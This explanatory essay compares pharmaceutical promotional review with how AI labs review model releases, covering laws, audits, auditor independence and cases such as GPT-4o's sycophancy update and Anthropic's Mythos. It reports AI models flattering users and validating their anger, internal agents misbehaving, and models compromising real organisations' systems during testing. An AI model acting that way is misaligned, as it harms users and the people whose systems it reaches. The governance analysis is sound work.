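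In California and New York, the state attorney general enforces the law. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, and its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%, which is smaller than the share of sales that British drug companies paid in industry charges.

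The laws may have more effect by exposing problems. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. California and Illinois bar retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, and require an anonymous internal reporting channel that gives monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Many of the drug-company insiders interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues said their superiors had dismissed their complaints. Monthly updates make complaints harder for managers to ignore, though they don't guarantee a better answer.

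The European Union's code of practice is more specific about who does what. Companies that sign it agree to base their decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks on a large scale, are acceptable. They must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. A board committee or another suitable independent body must oversee how the company manages these risks, and at least one member of management must support and monitor that work. Someone such as a head of internal audit must assure the board that the work is adequate.

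The code also deals with pressure on reviewers. Its examples of a healthy "risk culture" include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and staff who are independent enough to assess risks objectively. Signatories report on their models to the EU's AI Office and keep records of key risk decisions for at least ten years, much longer than UK drug companies must keep a promotional certificate.

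The EU's AI Act applies to the models a company offers there, even if the company hasn't signed the voluntary code. The European Commission enforces the act, and since August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. A lab may worry even more that the Commission could keep its model off the market.

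OpenAI's response to the code shows how a company can add oversight without changing who decides. Its Irish subsidiary is formally the provider of its models in the EU, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, doesn't explain whether those directors could keep Model A out of Europe if the chief executive had approved it. For details of how deployment decisions work, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach.

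### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Microsoft did not sign. Mascellino describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
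2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure resembles the one drug companies follow under integrity agreements. QOL, for example, also has internal monitoring, an outside reviewer and a board that must answer for the programme. The main difference is that QOL signed a contract the government can enforce, whereas Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*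 (Basu, 2026) describes it similarly.

The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns:

| What each company should have | By the end of |
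|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over model safety | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public schedule for putting technical safety controls in place | December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

These commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the audits have no completion deadline. The order of the other deadlines is also slightly odd. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have only a plan to review. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, when it will have little evidence of whether anyone follows them.

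The accord could still change a lot at some labs. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, no named board committee for risk at Google, and no oversight body in xAI's framework. If these companies keep their promises, each will have both an auditor and a committee. But as Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers decides whether a model is released, so the chief executive could still overrule Model A's safety staff even if they reported to a better-informed board.

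The federal government has stronger tools, including orders that don't require a company's consent. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used an export-control order in June 2026 to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security.

### Whether audits test procedure or substance

In a procedural audit of Model A's release, an auditor would check whether the lab ran the tests in its framework, sent the results to the right people and recorded the decision. A substantive audit would cover whether the tests were good enough and whether the decision was right.

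For example, suppose the lab's testers made 100 attempts to get dangerous biological advice out of Model A, and none succeeded. A procedural auditor would check that the report existed and that the chief executive had read it, then sign off. A substantive auditor would notice that 100 failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. If people made 10,000 such attempts a month, up to 300 of them might work. The substantive auditor might also test the model using methods the lab's testers hadn't thought of.

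About once a year, Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". QOL's outside reviewer works under a similar limit when it checks how the company reviews brochures.

In a separate process for substantive review, Anthropic gives outside experts a nearly unredacted Risk Report, and they publish comments on its reasoning, its evidence and any claims they dispute. This review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust also gained the power in April 2026 to demand an outside review at any time.

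Even then, the reviewers might comment too late to affect a decision. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board sees the report, and may require this later.

OpenAI requires regular outside audits of its security controls for High-capability models. These audits test whether someone could steal Model A, but not whether it is safe to release. Outside testing of capabilities and safeguards can be substantive, but OpenAI decides when to use it, based on whether it thinks a deployment warrants it and whether good testers are available.

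The Illinois audit looks mostly procedural. The auditor uses generally accepted auditing standards to check whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor could report that a lab had broken its own rules, but would have less basis to object to a weak rule that the lab had followed. The European Commission can go further because it can evaluate the model itself.

Under the accord, an external auditor assesses whether controls "are working". A control that lets dangerous requests through isn't working, however well the company documents it. But a company could ask the auditor to check only that the control exists and that staff have switched it on. What the auditor checks depends on the scope of the contract, which the company negotiates.

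### Who counts as independent

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes this criticism in detail. The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore make the same commitment and get very different audits. One lab might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole model.

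Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. She also runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Such rules would increase demand for its services and could keep out competitors without accreditation. Fortune discloses the connection at the top of the article.

Her main point is still right, and anyone can check it against the accord's terms. The Future of Life Institute, which doesn't sell audits, also complains that labs' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". The deadlines also make Desai's example more likely. A company that hires its auditor in December and writes its minimum standards in January may well ask the auditor for help with them, and the auditor would then be testing its own advice.

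Accreditation might not produce auditors who can judge a model like A. Accountants and security assessors know how to test controls and document evidence, but most have never tried to get dangerous biological information out of a language model. Researchers who can do that may never have carried out a formal audit. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise. She cites as progress a joint service from an accounting body and an AI certification company, which combines a standard audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

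Strict entry requirements for auditors could also come too early. Anthropic describes its external reviews as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them. A regulator that accredited only firms with long auditing records might exclude the small research groups that know most about how models fail. Desai herself warns that expensive audits could leave out smaller developers.

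An auditor's financial interest in keeping clients is a problem whoever does the work. The six signatories all need an auditor at the same time, and a firm that wrote a harsh report about one of them might worry about losing the other five as clients. In QOL's case, the government can at least reject the company's choice of reviewer, but the accord, as Desai and Mascellino describe it, gives nobody outside the company a similar power.

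Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are the most detailed that any of these labs has published. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. Anthropic excludes teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for it and similar companies. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

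Those rules would exclude some of the most obvious candidates, partly by design. However, Anthropic doesn't repeat them in its short clause on the annual procedural review, and they don't apply to the other five signatories. Illinois requires its auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but the first audit is more than a year away.

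## How release review at AI labs has worked in practice

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outsiders have to judge deployment review by the few decisions that have become public, mainly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, some former employees and explanations that companies published after something went wrong. Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because the lawsuit put its former executives under oath. The larger amount of evidence about OpenAI doesn't show that it reviews its models less carefully than other labs.

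### The board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major investors, had a joint Deployment Safety Board for their most capable models. In a 2023 description of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They had also agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or any later "downstream deployment". Also in 2023, OpenAI described the board as approving decisions "by either party" to deploy a model above a certain threshold. The board dealt only with deployment, so neither company needed its approval to train a model.

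On paper, this arrangement was stronger than OpenAI's current Safety Advisory Group because both companies needed the board's approval before a release. The Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive.

OpenAI named GPT-4 as the first deployment that qualified for the board's review. Two disputes followed, over whether Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public before the board had approved it, and whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrongly told a colleague that a later model could skip the board's review.

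### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the first dispute public in June 2024, in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which neither company had released. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He also said the board found out about the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

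Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this, saying the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the board's processes dated from 2021. Both could be true if the board began under another name or in another form, but then it is unclear which rules applied in 2022.

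Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of an April 2026 magazine investigation. The investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. If so, Kokotajlo was right on the main point, and the board never got the chance to judge the test, much as drug companies' reviewers never saw what sales representatives said to doctors.

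Opinions differ on how much this mattered. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that the Indian release posed little risk but set a poor precedent. Her view seems fair. GPT-4 was weak by today's standards, and a search engine that behaves oddly does limited damage. But the reviewers learned that a company could skip their review and still launch, and they would have had less authority over a later, more dangerous model.

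TechCrunch also describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He was back within days. So the episode had consequences for OpenAI's chief executive about a year later, even though Microsoft had run the test.

OpenAI also seems to have warned Microsoft about the risks of publicly launching a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft owned the search engine and decided when to launch, although OpenAI knew the model best.

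The process changed afterwards. OpenAI wrote that it was using lessons from the board's review of GPT-4 to design its Preparedness Framework. According to Lopatto (2026), who reported live from the trial, Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This is limited praise, but Toner is a critic of the company, so the improvement was probably real.

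### Murati's check with the lawyer

The second dispute came out at the same trial, in a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, she found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

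Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a different version, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reports. Molo hoped to prove these claims later and asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume they were true. The expert replied that a company's board could not accept such conduct.

Peters doesn't name the model in Murati's testimony, but it was probably also GPT-4 Turbo. If so, the two accounts conflict on whether a review took place. Murati's is the better evidence, because she was there, arranged the review herself and was speaking under oath, while Molo was arguing for a client. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also described the episode in a memo to the directors who later dismissed Altman. The memo isn't independent support, because Sutskever testified that he heard the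 story from Murati and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board.

When Molo asked Altman in court whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so", according to DW. The jury sided with him against Musk, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. But the case was about whether OpenAI had broken promises to remain a nonprofit, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati about one model.

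There may be an innocent explanation. A lawyer might say that a model "probably" falls below the threshold, and a busy chief executive might report this as a decision. Murati spoke of "misalignment" between the two men and called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

Either way, the model reached the board through an informal check. Murati doubted Altman's account of Kwon's legal opinion and asked Kwon himself. If she had been away or had trusted the account, the board might never have seen the model. If OpenAI had required Kwon to put any exemption in writing, she wouldn't have needed to rely on Altman's account.

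### The GPT-4o update

Reviewers saw OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, and some noticed that something was wrong. The update, released on 25 April, made the model then behind ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI later explained that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for people with poor mental health. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

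Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which test the model before users see it | Generally good results |
| A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare the results with the old one | The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who talk to the model and report their impressions | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

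OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the process.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The company writes "we decided", so readers can't tell who made the decision or whether any tester asked for a delay.

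A/B tests are a good way to measure what users prefer, but users may prefer sycophantic answers. Suppose 10,000 people each compare an old answer with a new one, and 53% prefer the new one. If people had no real preference, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. But the new answers could have produced this result by being more helpful or just more flattering. Adding another 90,000 people would make the preference more certain but wouldn't show the reason for it.

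OpenAI's testers judged the net impression, as Drug A's reviewers had to with the picture of the grandfather finishing a marathon, but the testers had no approved text to cite.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". He is right about this case, but this doesn't mean a tester's unease should always stop a launch. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 20 updates out of 100, and only four of the 20 are harmful. Blocking all 20 would stop 16 harmless updates, while testing each for a few more days would only delay the harmless ones. In this case, testers who were asked what felt off might well have answered that the model agreed with everything.

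After users complained, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within two days of the launch and then withdrew the update. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its deployment process. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the company said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it does other safety risks.

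These changes should catch the same fault if it recurs. They might still miss a new fault that users like and no test covers, depending on how much weight OpenAI now gives to a tester who can't yet explain what is wrong.

Before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, the team that tests for severe risks realised that its time would be tight, and OpenAI agreed on a fallback plan, the Sun Journal reported. An OpenAI representative said the team had the full support of top executives. A fallback can take a lot of pressure off reviewers. If the company has an older, tested version ready to launch on the same day, reviewers can refuse the new one without forcing it to cancel the event.

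### Mythos and Fable 5

Labs sometimes hold a model back. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model extremely good at finding security flaws in software. According to the Future of Life Institute, testing had shown that Mythos could find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, across virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

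Anthropic judged that this was too dangerous for an unrestricted release. The institute reads the policy in force at the time as giving the chief executive the final decision. The institute doesn't describe any reviewer's recommendation, so it isn't clear whether the safety staff had to argue for the restriction or everyone agreed from the start. If everyone agreed, the case shows that the lab could recognise a danger, but not that a reviewer could persuade an executive who wanted to launch.

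The evidence about Mythos was also unusually strong because other people can run a working attack and see whether it succeeds, so nobody at Anthropic had to rely on intuition. Similarly, a reviewer can prove that a drug advertisement omits a bleeding warning by comparing it with the label. GPT-4o's testers had much less to show their managers. The two decisions suggest that a lab is more likely to accept bad news when a reviewer can demonstrate it, although two cases at different companies can't establish that.

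In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with additional safeguards. The Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. The government gave national security as its reason and may have been weighing different risks from Anthropic's reviewers, such as which foreign users could reach the model, so the suspension doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers were wrong to release Fable 5. The institute adds that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so the government may have been worried more about what the newest models can do in general than about one company's review.

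A company that distributes another lab's model can also limit its release. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 to customers of its Azure cloud service only as a limited preview, because of safety concerns. Earlier that year, Microsoft had tested and deployed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in record time. With Grok 4, Microsoft had a customer relationship to protect and no stake in xAI's launch date, whereas in India three years earlier it had been the company in a hurry.

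### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had misbehaved. A deployment reviewer most needs to know what, if anything, people had checked before giving those agents access. An account of what an agent did shows this only if it also covers when staff began using the agent, who approved that use, and which test results the approvers had seen.

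OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't cover every agent that only OpenAI's staff use, so a model could be useful enough to work on the company's systems and still fall outside the framework. The institute advised OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use "rather than after", which implies that, as of June 2026, at least some of the assessment came after staff had started using the agents.

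Earlier review would have helped, but it wouldn't have caught everything. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 tasks. If reviewers test it on 1,000 tasks, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. If staff then give it 20,000 tasks in the first week, they should expect about two such incidents. Reviewers who cleared that agent would have done nothing wrong, provided they had limited what it could access and made sure someone was monitoring it.

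When an agent misbehaves, the review before its use may still have been careful, but the approval may not have covered the access the agent actually had. For example, a reviewer might approve an agent for writing code in a closed test environment, and a team might later connect it to the internet without asking again. Pharmaceutical review committees have the same problem when a salesperson uses an approved reprint in an unapproved way.

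OpenAI may have tightened its internal review in response to these incidents. It also dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI reviews an agent it starts using internally this month more closely than one it started using in May.

### Review boards in other organisations

Some banks and health organisations were already reviewing algorithms before use when most AI labs adopted safety frameworks. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them, including all four from the health sector, said their organisation had a board that reviewed algorithms. The table shows how those boards made decisions and measured their success.

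| Sector | How the board decides | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|
| Government | No power to decide | Not specified |
| Tech | No power to decide | Not yet determined |
| Health | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before deployment |
| Health | Unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health | The two chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews done and their outcomes |
| Health | No power to decide | Not specified |
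| Finance | Consensus | Number of overdue findings |
| Finance | Consensus | No public failures |

All five boards that could stop an algorithm were in health or finance. The board at the one tech company could only advise, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. One company can't represent an industry, but the pattern makes sense because banks already had staff who checked financial models, so they could add AI to an existing process whose authority nobody questioned. Ten of the 17 interviewees said this kind of integration with existing processes was important for success, more than named any other factor. Six named support from leaders, and one of them said that employees care about what their bosses care about.

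A finance interviewee said that the boards could approve low-risk uses almost instantly and took between two weeks and a month for complex ones. The extra month that Model A's safety staff wanted before launch would have been at the upper end of that range. At one health organisation, approval could take more than a year if the tool would work with electronic patient records.

The most common difficulty was money, which 13 interviewees mentioned. Seven said their organisations saw this kind of governance as a cost because it slowed development, and three said fast deployment ranked above ethics. But two, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise even when review was expensive. Some interviewees also worried that the staff responsible would be among the first to lose their jobs, since harms that never happened don't show up in performance figures. Promotional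 reviewers likewise have trouble proving that the FDA would have objected to a headline they refused.

Four interviewees worked in organisations where one person could approve algorithms, an arrangement close to the one at most AI labs. Interviewees liked its speed and clear responsibility, but listed drawbacks including conflicts of interest, overwork, narrow knowledge and disruption when the approver left. Three of the four organisations also had a board.

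None of the measures the eight boards use shows whether their decisions were right. The number of reviews measures only workload. An absence of public failures is as hard to interpret as a year without FDA letters. The number of problems caught before deployment is more useful, but it also rises when developers submit worse work.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but their evidence is mostly opinion. They contacted 35 people and interviewed 17, some of whom they recruited through a conference on fairness in AI, where people are likely to favour such boards. They had no record of decisions to check the interviews against. Of the nine people without a board, seven thought one would be promising, but they were guessing. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, when few organisations had AI agents working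 on their own systems. The study is more useful for showing how differently organisations set up these boards and how few can tell whether theirs works.

### Why most decisions stay private

That study keeps all its organisations anonymous and omits even the names of their boards, which would have identified the employers. AI labs have their own reasons for secrecy. A report on Model A's weak safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them, and people suing the company could use a record of safety staff objecting to a launch.

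Some of the secrecy has had less to do with safety. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or risk losing shares worth about $1.7 million. He refused. He and other current and former employees then published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. OpenAI responded that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline. It promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

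One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that an outside audit is of little use if the company's lawyers keep the paperwork confidential under legal privilege.

The decisions that become public are an unrepresentative sample. The Indian test came out because a former researcher who had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement talked about it. Murati's story came out because Musk sued, and the GPT-4o decision drew attention because millions of people could see the result. If a lab's reviewers persuade it to fix a dangerous model quietly before launch, users see no problem and nobody has a reason to sue. Mythos is an exception because Anthropic chose to publicise what the model could do.

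Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI's safety procedures "rarely seemed to slow anything down", in the New York Times's paraphrase, is hard to assess. If a board approves 50 models out of 50, developers may have fixed every serious problem beforehand because they knew the board would ask, or the board may approve whatever it gets. Telling these apart would require seeing the earlier versions, the reviewers' comments and any cases in which an executive went ahead regardless. Even for the model that Murati sent to the Deployment Safety Board, her testimony, as Peters reports it, establishes only that a review took place, not what the board thought of the model.

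## Which parts of pharmaceutical review would work for AI deployment

Drug companies' review systems can keep earlier versions of promotional material and the comments on them. An AI lab could keep similar records for every model, which outsiders would need to judge the lab's reviewers. Several other parts of promotional review would transfer about as easily, but the lab first has to decide what its reviewers are reviewing.

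### Reviewing what a lab claims about its model

Promotional reviewers judge claims about a drug, so the closest equivalent at an AI lab is a review of its safety claims, such as "Model A gives amateurs no significant help in making a biological weapon". Labs already make claims like this in risk reports, safety cases and system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Reviewers can ask what a claim means and whether the evidence supports it, as promotional reviewers do with a headline in a drug advertisement.

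Outside reviewers of claims about AI models have found the kind of mistake that a medical reviewer should catch by checking a claim against its source table. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the argument and found that a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

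METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. The conclusion was probably true, but the report didn't establish it. In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A committee that decides before release can't use that kind of evidence.

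*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition, much as Drug A's medical reviewer had to ask what an "event" was. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to deploy the model. If DeepMind wrote it only as research, the reviewers held it to a stricter standard than it was meant to meet.

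California already treats some AI safety claims a little like drug advertising. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers of the most advanced models from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models. The law defines these models by the computing power used in training, so a dangerous model trained with less could fall outside it. It also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators added that exemption while amending the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A lab that wants to rely on the exemption would benefit from recording who checked each statement and against what evidence, so it has a selfish reason to review its claims properly.

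Drug A's reviewers can stop once the advertisement is accurate, but a lab's reviewers also need a list of claims that must be true before anyone may use the model. The claim "Model A gives amateurs a lot of help with biological weapons" could be clear, well supported and a very good reason not to release the model.

### What carries over and what needs changing

Tying claims to evidence needs the least adaptation. Drug companies mark the passage that supports each claim, and a lab could link each safety claim to the test results and full transcripts behind it. A colleague at Anthropic could probably have found the missing survey answer in minutes with a link to the raw answers.

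Freezing the approved version matters more for a model than for a brochure, and is easier to verify. An old version came back into use at Colonis. To prevent this with a model, software can compute a fingerprint of the model file that changes if a single digit does, and block the launch of any file that doesn't match the approved one. But OpenAI could alter GPT-4o's behaviour without changing the file, just by editing its standing instructions, so an approval should also cover the instructions, the safeguards, the tools the model can use and the people who may use it.

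The written record should go further than the UK certificate, which doesn't have to mention the signatory's doubts. A lab should record each objection and why it accepted or rejected it, and keep the version that the reviewers first saw. When METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic, it asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. For the two 2026 reports, METR published reviews of the original and revised versions and recommended that readers refer to the first. Someone who saw only a corrected report might think that nobody had found anything wrong with it. However, people who expect a lawsuit may write less down if the lab keeps a full record.

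Separate approvals would work for AI deployment, but the experts would be different. For Model A, the lab needs a biologist who understands the hazard, someone who attacks the safeguards, an engineer who knows what the model will be connected to, and a lawyer. Each should have to agree in writing. Manatt advises promotional reviewers to share their comments before the meeting, but Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess the evidence individually before any discussion, to avoid groupthink. A lab should follow Barrett and colleagues, because a reviewer who has just read someone else's reassuring comment may look less carefully. At least one reviewer should also test the model directly, so that the reviewers don't all depend on the same report.

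A named signatory would have to judge the whole case, which the specialists might each leave to someone else. But UK signatories belong to a registered profession, which gives them some standing outside the company, and AI safety staff have no equivalent. A signatory can also be wrong, as Organon's was. So the signature should be required in addition to the specialists' approvals, and the manager in charge of the launch shouldn't be able to choose the signatory or punish a refusal.

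Letting a senior executive settle escalated disputes, as US drug companies usually do and OpenAI does, works well enough for arguments about wording. But if a reviewer objects that a model could cause severe harm, the executive should be able to override the objection only if a board committee reads it before launch and agrees.

Serious failures of AI models can be very rare, so sampling after release would need to cover far more than the 40 entries that QOL's outside reviewer checks from each call plan. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. For an even chance,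 Anthropic would have needed to sample about 29,000 runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Software can read all of them, whereas no drug company can listen to every sales conversation. People still have to act on what the software finds. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed as false alarms some warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn. It is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. Requiring a second person to agree to each dismissal would also help and would take little extra work.

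Outside enforcement is the one feature of pharmaceutical review that a lab can't supply for itself. A regulatory reviewer at a drug company can show marketing a recent FDA letter about a similar headline. The closest labs have come is a voluntary assessment in early 2026, when METR examined the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that any of them could have left the assessment without the public finding out, and that they could redact non-public information about themselves. Unlike the FDA, METR depends on good relations with the companies it reviews, which affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

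Powers to demand outside review achieve little if nobody uses them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but hadn't, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep access to confidential information to verify labs' safety claims. It also proposes a body that could put pressure on auditors by withdrawing accreditation from bad ones. To put pressure on labs, it suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI and clarify which AI risks insurers cover. Government contracts might well matter more to a large lab than a $1 million fine.

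### Objections to the comparison

Model A has no approved labelling, so its reviewers can't work as quickly as Drug A's. A lab can partly make up for the missing labelling by writing a release standard before it tests the model. The standard would list the claims that must hold, define their terms and specify which test results would count against them. Otherwise, the team could choose its tests after seeing the results and pick ones that the model passed, which would be no better than Lundbeck's post hoc analysis.

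A company that writes its own standard can also loosen it, as labs have done with their safety frameworks. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering a system in which the most advanced models would need approval. A regulator with that power could write something closer to a drug label, but this would be hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a model's downstream effects are uncertain and that a lab can release it in many different ways. Drug A's label covers its use in people who have had a heart attack, while Model A might both write software for a bank and answer a teenager's chemistry questions.

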